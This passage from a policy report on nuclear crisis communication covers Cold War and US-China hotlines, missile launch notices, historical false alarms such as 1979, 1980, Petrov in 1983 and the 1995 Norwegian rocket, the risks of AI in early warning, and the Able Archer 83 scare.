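Two days later, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American ship. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and explained that American aircraft were flying to the scene. Kosygin, who had not heard about the attack, passed the information to Egypt. Thompson thought Johnson had used the hotline the right way and that the message made a big impression on the Soviets. Nobody has shown that the Soviets would otherwise have mistaken the aircraft for an American intervention, so how much danger the message averted is a matter of judgement.

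The hotline did less to bring about the ceasefire agreement of 6 June. Johnson wrote that morning to suggest a ceasefire and a withdrawal, but Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations agreed to a ceasefire without a withdrawal. Thompson believed Kosygin now wanted to get out of this deal. Simon and Simon cite instructions from Moscow that allowed the ambassador to accept it if he could get nothing better. On either account, the delay hurt the Soviets, because Thompson thought Washington would probably have accepted a withdrawal clause.

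On 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria, Kosygin threatened over the hotline that the Soviet Union would take whatever steps were necessary, "including military", unless the troops stopped within hours. Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure those words were there.

Johnson sent a calm reply with no threat in it. According to Harold Saunders of the National Security Council staff, in *Memorandum for the Record*, a senior official also left the meeting to press the Israeli ambassador for a ceasefire. But when Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, suggested turning the US Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, Johnson agreed. They expected Soviet submarines to see the ships turn and report it to Moscow. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* cites 1967 as a case in which the United States used the line to prevent misunderstanding of its fleet movements. That fits the *Liberty*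 message, but on 10 June Johnson moved the fleet to send the Soviets a message.

The fighting stopped that day. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to the level-headed American response, and consider Kosygin's ultimatum reckless even though it worked. They add that the exchange moved too fast for other sources of information. Moscow had told a KGB officer to find out over lunch with an American official how Washington would react if the Soviets intervened, but the crisis was nearly over by the time they ate.

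### The war of 1973

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the United States and the Soviet Union arranged a ceasefire that soon broke down. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev protested over the hotline on 23 October, in a message published as *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973). It reached Washington at 12:36 p.m., and President Nixon replied at 1:10 p.m. that he understood the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire but that he would insist Israel respect it. Despite the quick reply, Brezhnev was still complaining the next day that Israel was taking new territory.

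The most dangerous message of the war apparently did not go over the hotline. On the evening of 24 October, Washington received the letter published as *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973). Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise have to consider acting alone. The surviving copy has no hotline marking and is among the papers that Dobrynin exchanged with Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state.

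Kissinger wanted a response that would shock the Soviets. The National Security Archive says Brezhnev's letter prompted the United States to raise the alert level of its nuclear forces. Nixon's written answer reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 the next morning, according to the Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*. By then Brezhnev had waited more than seven and a half hours for an explanation, although two days earlier the hotline had brought him an answer in about half an hour.

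Kissinger told a colleague that night that the Soviets were exploiting Nixon's weakness during the Watergate scandal. Sergey Radchenko's *Stumbling Toward Armageddon* (2018) argues from newer evidence that Moscow was simply managing the crisis badly. If he is right, Kissinger misread Soviet motives even though he had Brezhnev's words in front of him.

The leaders returned to the hotline on 26 October. Brezhnev's message began to arrive shortly after 9 p.m. but did not reach the White House Situation Room until 11:35. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon promised to raise with Israel the supply of food and medicine to a trapped Egyptian army. He also defended the American reaction to Brezhnev's letter of 24 October by quoting from it, but his quotation has "promptly" where the English text of the letter has "jointly". Brezhnev had threatened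 to act alone if Washington refused to act with him, but Nixon's wording changed the condition to Washington being slow to act.

### Later upgrades and the risk reduction centres

Washington and Moscow agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, which were less vulnerable than the cables. Under the *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984), they added fax machines so leaders could send maps and charts as well as text. They later added email, chat and video. These changes made the link faster and more robust, but leaders still had to agree on what to say.

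In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital to exchange routine notices, such as those about missile launches. A duty officer can send a standard notice without asking a president what it should say. Governments can still stop these exchanges. In 2023 Russia halted the notifications and data required by New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and the United States did the same, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Within hours of the treaty's expiry in February 2026, the Pentagon announced that the two countries would resume a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021 (The Moscow Times, 2026).

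### Calls from Washington to Beijing

The United States has tried to build similar links with China. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), the two countries announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in 1998, agreed on a defence telephone link between their militaries in 2008, and added video to the defence link in 2015. The paper also lists what happened when American officials tried to call in tense moments, on these links or by other means.

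| Year | Occasion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American intelligence aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2020 | Beijing feared an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reached his counterpart and reassured him |
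| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan | Milley and Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The US Navy shot down a Chinese balloon that had entered American airspace | China's defence minister refused Austin's call |

In 2023, the link went unused because China declined to talk, not because the equipment failed. China's defence ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. American officials had believed that the link was meant for exactly this kind of incident.

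The call that worked came in the autumn of 2020, when Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, assured his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not manufacture a crisis with China before the election. Freeman and McFarland give part of the credit to unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts, through which the Pentagon had learned what Beijing feared, so Milley knew what reassurance to give.

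China usually returns to negotiations after a crisis. The talks that produced the presidential link followed a 1996 confrontation over Taiwan, and the defence link followed a year of quarrels over a Chinese anti-satellite test and American ships' access to Hong Kong. In November 2025, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced after meeting his Chinese counterpart that the two militaries should set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate". *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025), an article in the US military magazine The Watch, lists several earlier talks, including a September 2024 video call between senior commanders, and cites a Politico report that such talks had not produced a reliable crisis link.

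### Seatbelts for speeders

Freeman and McFarland argue that Beijing sees crisis hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders". Chinese leaders suspect that a reliable hotline would make the United States feel safe enough to send more ships and aircraft close to China.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of American patrols lead to a clash, and that a hotline would cut this to 1%. If the United States then doubled its patrols from 100 a year to 200, the expected number of clashes would still be two. China would be no safer and would face twice as many patrols. It would gain from the hotline only if the number of patrols less than doubled.

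The argument is about what Chinese leaders are thought to believe, and Freeman and McFarland do not show that American commanders take more risks when they have a hotline. Ignoring calls has not driven the US Navy away from China's coast. But a government that sees the patrols as the problem has little reason to help make them safer. Freeman and McFarland add that Beijing wants Washington to address what Beijing considers the root cause of the tension, which is American refusal to accept China's political system and its "core interests".

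They also suggest that calls go unanswered because of how the Chinese government works. Information flows mainly downwards, and an official who talked to foreigners without permission might be accused of being under foreign influence. So nobody wants to answer until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days.

This probably explains some of the delay. But the Soviet government was also secretive and centralised, and its leaders still used the hotline. The Politburo was in session throughout the 1967 war and could approve messages within hours, and on 10 June within minutes. Chinese leaders could presumably meet as quickly if they thought a call was urgent enough.

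Freeman and McFarland suggest that hotlines often do not prevent miscalculation. Chinese writers on strategy describe crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call might waste. Hu Bo of Peking University adds that China, as the weaker military power, cannot be as open as the United States. By contrast, Schelling wrote that the Soviet Union and the United States each feared a surprise attack and knew that the other did too.

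Silence has a drawback for China as well. In the signalling game, a state should become more suspicious when a rival fails to send a customary reassurance. But Beijing ignores calls so often that Washington can infer very little from its silence. American officials may therefore be slow to notice if China one day stops answering because it is preparing to fight.

### Text messages and acknowledgements

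Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks, proposes a text-based link between Washington and Beijing, and Freeman and McFarland support the idea. A text link is easier to protect from wartime damage than a voice link, and officials do not have to improvise their answers. The system could also let a junior official confirm receipt of a message without formally replying to it.

Text has another advantage when the other side is unwilling to talk. China's defence minister refused Austin's call in 2023, but a written message could still have reached him, and he could have read it without appearing to accept the conversation. His staff would have had to pass it on, which is why the 1963 agreement's promise of prompt delivery matters.

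An acknowledgement would show Washington only that the line was working. When a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in 2016, the Americans radioed to ask for it back. The ship's crew acknowledged the messages and then ignored them.

Text is also a poor way to negotiate. Simon and Simon found the written exchanges of 1967 cumbersome, and diplomats at the United Nations did most of the bargaining. A telephone or video call would be quicker, but would bring back the risk of misunderstanding that led the designers of the first hotline to choose teleprinters. A sensible arrangement might use text for facts and warnings, and keep conversation for negotiators who have time to prepare.

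### When a call gets an answer

In 2015, after Russia joined the war in Syria, American and Russian officers set up a telephone line to keep their aircraft from colliding or firing on each other. They routinely used it to say where their aircraft would be. In April 2017, the United States also used it to warn Russian forces before firing missiles at a Syrian air base. Russia announced it was suspending the arrangement in protest, but later resumed it.

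The officers could answer because both sides wanted to protect their own pilots, and they could say where an aircraft would fly without accepting the other side's policy in Syria. But the usefulness of such a line depends on officers giving accurate information. In February 2018, American officers called to ask about a force advancing on their position, and the Russians said it was not theirs. American aircraft and artillery then attacked the force, which included Russian mercenaries.

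Leaders also tend to answer when they need something from the caller. In 1967 and 1973, Moscow wanted Washington to restrain Israel, and Washington wanted to keep Soviet troops out of the fighting. In 2020, Beijing wanted to know whether an attack was coming. In 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023, by contrast, the caller was the government that Beijing blamed for the crisis. Chinese leaders may have thought answering would make them look weak or forgiving, and they seem not to have feared an imminent attack that talking could prevent.

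These cases are a small and uneven sample. Simon and Simon count 11 known times that Washington or Moscow used the hotline during the Cold War, but only the 1967 messages are readily available to scholars. Refused calls are also more likely to make the news than routine calls that go well.

Governments could make hotlines easier to answer by agreeing in advance on what a duty officer may say without seeking approval. The officer could confirm that a message has arrived, give an aircraft's position or say that an investigation has begun, without committing the government to anything more. Explaining why an AI system had crossed a border would be harder, because even the country's leaders might not yet know.

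## Launch notices and shared early warning

A launch notice is easier to check than a reassuring hotline message, which a government usually has to take on trust. If the United States announces that it will fire a test missile from California towards the Marshall Islands on Tuesday, Russian officers can see on their own screens whether a missile leaves that area and flies in that direction. Shared early warning also lets each side check an alarm when nobody has announced a launch.

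### How a warning system raises an alarm

In 2018 the United States released a redacted copy of its 2011 instructions for missile-warning crews. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes the three steps in the instructions. In detection, a sensor or its operator picks out a possible launch against a background that includes the aurora, solar glare and known satellites. In discrimination, analysts and computers use its position and direction to work out whether it threatens the United States or its allies. In notification, they report their findings to the command centres. Crews can adjust the balance between missed launches and false reports, but the instructions state that false reports "can never be eliminated".

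The main safeguard is a rule that two kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, should confirm an attack. Satellites detect the heat of rocket exhaust, while radars bounce radio waves off the missile itself, so sunlight that fools a heat sensor should not show up on radar.

Crews have little time to apply the rule. By the 1970s American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile fired from Soviet territory, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). An earlier system for detecting missiles launched from submarines off the American coast gave three to seven minutes.

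### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, a large Soviet attack appeared on the screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Software that simulated an attack had somehow fed into the live display. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) recounts that after six minutes the satellites had still not confirmed the attack.

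Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning warning that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He believed Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive links the call to the 1979 alarm, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

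The 1980 alarm came from a faulty computer chip that cost less than 50 cents. To test the circuits, NORAD constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs what followed in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2:25 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, showed two missiles, then 200. Two minutes later, the command ordered crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. At 2:28, NORAD declared that its sensors showed nothing, but the duty officer at the Pentagon called a conference at 2:39 and raised its level at 2:49. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific at 2:51. The conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false reading.

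Officers used sensor data to stop the escalation in both cases, but slowly in 1980. They could see that the satellites and radars had found nothing, yet they still gave weight to random numbers on a screen because they had checklists to follow when such numbers appeared. When the error recurred on 6 June, the bomber crews went to their aircraft again, although NORAD already knew about the fault.

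Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. It had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). Missiles from the United States would have taken roughly half an hour to arrive. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because he doubted that Washington would start a war with only five missiles and he knew the system was new. Several higher commands would also have examined the alarm, so Chatham House probably claims too much when it credits him with saving the world, but Petrov could not have known what those commands would decide.

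### What an alarm means on a quiet day and in a crisis

The chance that an alarm is real depends partly on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, and the chance of an attack on a quiet day is one in a million. Over 100 million such days, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm would mean about a 1% chance of attack.

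Now suppose that a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in 100. In a million such days there would be 10,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 9,900, and 99 false alarms on the remaining days. The same alarm from the same equipment now means about a 99% chance of attack. If p is the chance of attack that day and f is the daily chance of a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives:

P(attack, given an alarm) = 0.99p / (0.99p + (1 − p)f)

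Launch notices reduce f. The table shows what happens if they remove nine in ten false alarms.

| Chance that an alarm is real | Quiet day | Crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm once in 10,000 days | about 1% | about 99% |
| False alarm once in 100,000 days | about 9% | about 99.9% |

On quiet days, launch notices make false alarms ten times rarer, but each remaining alarm deserves more attention than before. In a crisis, notices hardly change how likely an alarm is to be real. They help by preventing false alarms, because a leader who accepts these figures will be almost certain that any alarm is real.

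The figures are invented, and nobody can measure the daily chance of a nuclear attack, so a leader has to estimate it from his own beliefs about the rival. A government that already expects a surprise attack, as Moscow did when it set up its RYAN intelligence programme, will tend to believe a false alarm. The calculation also treats all alarms alike, whereas Petrov sensibly took the small number of missiles as a sign that the alarm was false.

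Real crews deal with far more signals than these figures suggest. Podvig reports that in 1979 and 1980, American command centres held some 1,500 to 2,000 low-level conferences a year about sensor signals and judged fewer than 100 a year to be potential threats to North America. With a launch notice, crews can settle such a case quickly if the signal comes from a planned test. But notices could not have prevented the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, because in each case nobody had launched anything.

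### Notices from 1971 to 2024

The United States and the Soviet Union took the first step in 1971 with the Accidents Measures Agreement, which requires each side to announce planned missile launches that will leave its territory and fly towards the other. Under Article 2, each must also report an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. Article 3, as given in CVCE's *Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on measures*, requires each side to tell the other if its warning system detects "unidentified objects" or shows signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war.

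The false alarm of 1979 did not fit Article 3 well. A simulated attack on NORAD's screens was arguably neither an unidentified object nor interference, and each government decides for itself whether an event is dangerous enough to report. After American newspapers reported the alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter. He was especially worried that top American leaders had reportedly not known about it at the time. Washington called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", but Moscow had good reason to care. When reporters asked a US defence official whether an American alert might set off a chain reaction once Soviet officers detected it, he said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

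The 1971 agreement also left out missiles that stayed within a country's own territory or flew away from the other side. An agreement of 1972 required warnings to ships and aircraft about danger areas at sea, but a warning did not have to say that the danger was a missile. In 1988 the two governments closed most of these gaps. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* gives the terms:

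- Each side announces every launch of a long-range land-based missile or a submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.
- The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down.
- A notice stays valid for four days, and a side that postpones the launch within that time or cancels it need not say so.
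- For a launch from a submarine, it is enough to name the sea or the quarter of the ocean.

These terms let a radar crew know what to expect without revealing a submarine's exact position. A dishonest government could announce a test to hide an attack, but the notice would cover only missiles flying from the stated launch area to the stated impact area, so it would do little to disguise hundreds of missiles aimed at cities and bases.

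The agreement has outlasted New START. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues report in *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) that the exchange continues. They conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states have survived where broader and more intrusive ones have failed. Announcing a test takes each side very little effort, and both gain because the other side's crews stay calm.

Russia and China signed their own notification agreement in 2009. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Ballistic missile launch notification agreement entered into force* reports that Russia's parliament extended it to 2030. China has resisted a similar agreement with the United States, citing operational security and intelligence gathering. A rival that knows when and where a missile will fly can send ships and aircraft to watch it. China also has not joined the Hague Code of Conduct, under which 145 states have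 committed to announce ballistic missile and space launches. But in 2024 it notified several countries, including the United States, of a long-range missile test over the Pacific.

Alberque and colleagues see the 2024 notice as a possible shift and want Washington to build on it at summits. But one voluntary notice does not establish a practice. If China launches its next missile unannounced, American officers will not know whether its policy has changed or the 2024 notice was a one-off. Notices also cannot cover accidental launches, such as the missile India fired into Pakistan in 2022.

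### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators took it for a possible missile. According to one history excerpted in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), the scientists had notified more than 30 countries, including Russia, but nobody passed the notice to the radar crews. A Russian newspaper account adds that the notice gave the launch site but not the exact time, which depended on the weather.

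Frontline's *A Close Call* notes that the rocket's path resembled that of an American Trident missile, which could have reached Russia from that area in ten minutes. Petrov's reasoning would not have helped much here, because Russian planners thought an American attack might begin with a single nuclear missile, detonated high in the atmosphere to blind their radars before the main attack. The 1988 agreement may have made the rocket look more threatening, because it required Washington to announce Trident tests and Washington had announced none.

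President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. A former CIA official later called the episode "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Podvig doubts it was that dangerous and rates the danger at three out of ten. He told Russia Matters that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin and that Russian procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil before firing back. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later.

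Several people had reason to exaggerate. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of Russia's power during the war in Chechnya, and officers in charge of missile warning were trying to keep control of their branch. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, believed the alarm did reach the briefcase, but he too wrote that the system stood down within minutes and that the alert reportedly never got to the missile bases. There is better evidence that the notice went astray than that war was close. Governments can cheaply keep notices from going astray, for example by having the radar crew, rather than the ministry that receives each notice, confirm it.

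### Two centres for shared warning data

In September 1998, Yeltsin and President Clinton agreed to share warning data. Both governments worried that computers might misread the date when the year 2000 began and report missiles that did not exist. Russia pulled out in March 1999 in protest at NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The United States persuaded it to return, and the two defence ministers signed an agreement that September.

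The Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability opened at an air force base in Colorado that December. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American translators, who watched data from NORAD and could reach Moscow on a secure telephone line, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* records that the centre's officers saw Russian forces fire three short-range missiles into Chechnya, but were more surprised by Yeltsin's resignation. The centre worked as an organisation, but its crews never had to resolve a false alarm.

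The permanent version was to be the Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. US and Russian officials agreed to build it just before Clinton and Vladimir Putin met on 4 June 2000. The text in the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* provides for an uninterrupted exchange of data on missile and space rocket launches. The centre would also have stored launch notices, which might have prevented a repeat of the Norwegian mix-up. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) reported that the centre would cost $7 million and open in a converted schoolhouse in June 2001.

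The United States and Russia never built their shared warning centre. Fox News reported that a Pentagon official, Philip Jamison, attributed this to Russia wanting the United States to pay tax on imported equipment and accept liability for the construction. In Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*, Admiral James Ellis also blamed liability and cost-sharing. Alberque and colleagues point instead to disputes over missile defence and trust. Both explanations can be true, because the two governments could have settled the tax bill on a $7 million building if they had wanted it badly enough.

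The Colorado centre had been much easier to agree on because it had a fixed deadline, needed no new building in Russia, and did not require the Russian military to admit American officers to its control rooms. Moscow had backed away from an earlier plan to let them in.

Sharing data would have improved early warning. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who had long argued for a joint centre, estimated that the two systems together would perform 20 to 70% better than either alone, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes*. The gain would have been clearest for launches by other countries, which neither side had a reason to hide.

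Data from a possible attacker is harder to use. Suppose Russia's system reports an American attack on the crisis day in the example above, when an alarm means a 99% chance of attack, but the American feed shows nothing. The feed would show nothing in a false alarm, but an attacker would want the same. If an attacker could always falsify the feed, the chance of attack would stay at 99%. If it could do so only once in a thousand attempts, the chance would fall to about 9%. A shared feed can calm a frightened rival only if it is very hard to fake. The planned centre's feed might not have been hard enough to fake because, according to Cole (2000) in *Strategic Weapons*, each side would withhold the source of its data and could degrade some of it for secrecy.

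### AI in warning systems

Supporters of AI in early warning hope it will reduce false alarms without missing more attacks. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents both this argument and the opposing view that automation in nuclear systems is highly dangerous. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Chris McGuire expects AI to be "hugely beneficial" to American warning systems, as long as the president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons. NTI (2025), a US nuclear-risk organisation, says AI could increase confidence in warnings but also create new routes to nuclear escalation.

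Better software could certainly recognise sunlight on clouds, but it would be much harder to show that it detects 99% of attacks, because nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. Engineers have to train and test the software on exercises, missile tests and simulations. Software trained mostly on simulated attacks might well have classified the simulated attack of 1979 as real.

AI could also make a false alarm harder to dismiss. In 1980 an officer who doubted the display could call NORAD, and staff there could check its sensors. Podvig asks what would happen if the display showed an assessment by a sophisticated AI system instead of a number. A call to NORAD might not resolve the doubt if staff there did not know how the system had reached its conclusion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that decision-makers may rely too heavily on AI in a crisis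 if they do not recognise its limitations, including how easily an adversary can manipulate it.

Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, find that Chinese military researchers want to combine data from many sensors into a single assessment, often using machine learning. This can reduce random errors and save time, but an officer who sees only the combined assessment may not be able to tell whether the satellites and the radars each detected a missile independently. Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a firm two-sensor rule, though they stress that secrecy makes this hard to judge.

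A second warning system adds much less confidence if it shares errors with the first. Suppose satellites and radars each detect 99% of attacks and each raise a false alarm once in 10,000 days. If their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, and a double alarm on a quiet day means about a 99% chance of attack. Now suppose the same software processes both sets of data, and one false alarm in ten comes from the software and affects both. False double alarms become about a thousand times more common, and a double alarm on a quiet day means only about a 9% chance of attack. Officers who still believed the two alarms were independent would greatly overestimate the chance of attack.

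American engineers guard against a simple version of this mistake. Warning messages travel over a fast route and a slower backup route, and Hayes explains that the system deletes the second copy so that nobody treats one report as two. Software cannot as easily detect duplication when two sensors, or two countries, make the same error because their AI systems learned from similar data. If Washington and Beijing then compared warnings, each would confirm the other's false alarm.

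An attacker could also produce matching errors deliberately. In 1980 a Senate inquiry raised the concern that an adversary might plant stray data to confuse American crews. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* adds that someone could use deepfakes to impersonate superiors in the conference that assesses an alarm. A channel for shared data would give such an attacker another way in, and a third country that wanted a war between the two states could use it.

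### What rivals could tell each other about AI warning

A government could reveal quite a lot about its procedures without helping an attacker. It could say whether AI only advises the officers who assess an alarm, and whether those officers can still see each sensor's data separately. Richter and Tom treat both practices as signs that China has safeguards, along with separate algorithms for each type of sensor and leaders who openly discuss false alarms. They currently find few such signs in Chinese military writing. A government could also announce when it brings new warning software into service. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposes notices of new AI-enabled military systems, modeled on the 1971 agreement.

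The American instructions show roughly what the United States keeps secret. Hayes could read about the two-sensor rule and the procedures for reporting a launch, but the censors removed the system's performance measures and the method for sending reports if both main ground stations fail. For an AI system, the equivalent secrets would include the signals it tends to miss, its training data and the level of confidence at which it raises an alarm. An attacker who knew these could design a launch that the system would miss, or create signals that it would mistake for a launch.

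A rival would therefore have to take most statements about AI warning on trust. It can check a launch notice with radar, but it can't see whether officers consult separate sensor readings before believing the software. Hayes still wants nuclear-armed states to share their warning procedures, partly because they lack even a common vocabulary for discussing them. If Chinese officers knew that an American alert could begin before anyone had confirmed an attack, they would have another innocent explanation for bombers starting their engines.

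An agreement would also have to cover false alarms generated by software. Article 3 of the 1971 agreement mentions unidentified objects and interference, but a warning system might report missiles when neither was present. Governments would be reluctant to explain such an alarm because a rival could learn from the explanation how to cause another. They could still report at once that the alarm was false and that their forces were standing down, without disclosing the cause.

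## Exercises: misread, announced and held together

Officers can often settle a false alarm by checking another sensor. A military exercise is harder to dismiss because the troops, aircraft and coded orders are real. An army practising for war moves units, readies weapons and tests the messages that would order an attack, much as it would just before starting a war, and a rival can't be sure it will stop there. India's Brasstacks exercise of 1986–87 alarmed Pakistan for this reason. The most disputed case is a NATO exercise of November 1983.

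### Able Archer 83

Every autumn NATO practised defending Western Europe in a series of exercises called Autumn Forge. *The War Scare That Wasn't*, by the historian Simon Miles, describes the 1983 scenario, in which Soviet troops cross into West Germany on 4 November using chemical weapons. NATO responds with chemical weapons, then fires nuclear weapons at East European cities, then launches an all-out attack. NATO rehearsed the nuclear part from 7 to 11 November in Able Archer, the last exercise in the series. It was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff practise making decisions and sending messages without sending armies into the field.

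Relations were already bad. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that these would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes.

According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, NATO also used the exercise to try out new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It also simulated moving its forces from normal readiness through several stages of alert, whereas in earlier exercises they had been on general alert throughout.

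The Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies watched Able Archer every year, but in 1983 they also flew more than 36 intelligence flights, and Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Crews moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would deliver them. Other flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

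### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

In 1984 American intelligence analysts told President Reagan that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was propaganda. The Board, a panel that advises the president on intelligence, reviewed the evidence in 1989, reading hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, though it could not tell how much. It concluded that the United States might have unknowingly put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

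The Board's best evidence is that Soviet commanders ordered many of these steps to be hidden from American intelligence, whereas a government that raises an alert to frighten its rival wants the rival to notice. The commanders may have been preparing to strike first, or they may have wanted to be able to hit back without provoking the attack they feared. Against this, American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation, although the Board doubted that it would have detected one.

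Miles used archives in former Warsaw Pact countries and found little alarm. East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear communications every hour and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo, which would have had to approve a pre-emptive strike, discussed mainly domestic business at its next two meetings. By contrast, it had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down.

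The timing also weakens the Board's account. Miles dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. If Soviet commanders had suspected that the exercise was cover for a nuclear strike, they would hardly have ended the alert then. The Board says only that the alert had apparently ended by 11 November.

Both sides cite Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces. He told the National Security Archive (2018) that his unit and others went on "combat alert" and that the chief of the General Staff followed the exercise constantly. Miles quotes him as saying that commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise. Both statements can be true, because a cautious commander might put missile crews on alert against an attack he thinks very unlikely.

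Shortly after Able Archer, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were increasingly difficult to tell from a real deployment for an attack. He had a propaganda motive for writing this in a newspaper, but the National Security Archive also found the complaint in a confidential journal of the General Staff, where there was less reason to write for a foreign audience.

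Much of the story that war was close comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. A CIA historical study (1997) judged genuine fear "closer to the truth" than disinformation as an explanation of the wider war scare. But Miles points out that the study relied on Gordievsky's published recollections for the Soviet reaction to Able Archer, so it does not independently confirm them.

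On this evidence, Soviet commanders took precautions, but nobody has shown that Soviet leaders expected an attack that week or considered striking first. Even the National Security Archive, which takes the danger seriously, accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch.

The American reaction could still have made the exercise dangerous. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in return. The Board thought he and his colleagues acted correctly, but "out of instinct", because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might fear an attack. If he had advised the opposite, Soviet officers watching a simulated alert would have seen it become a real one. That would have been the second step in a spiral of escalation, even if nobody in Moscow had panicked beforehand.

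The Board therefore wanted intelligence estimates to set out each plausible explanation, with its probability and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. An analyst in 1984 might reasonably have thought propaganda was the most likely explanation. But if he acted on that and was wrong, the United States would go on alarming a frightened nuclear power.

### How RYAN found what it was looking for

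Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers in 1981 that their main task was not to miss preparations for a nuclear attack. The programme that followed was named RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". KGB officers abroad looked for signs of preparation, and specialists in Moscow worked on computers to assess the danger.

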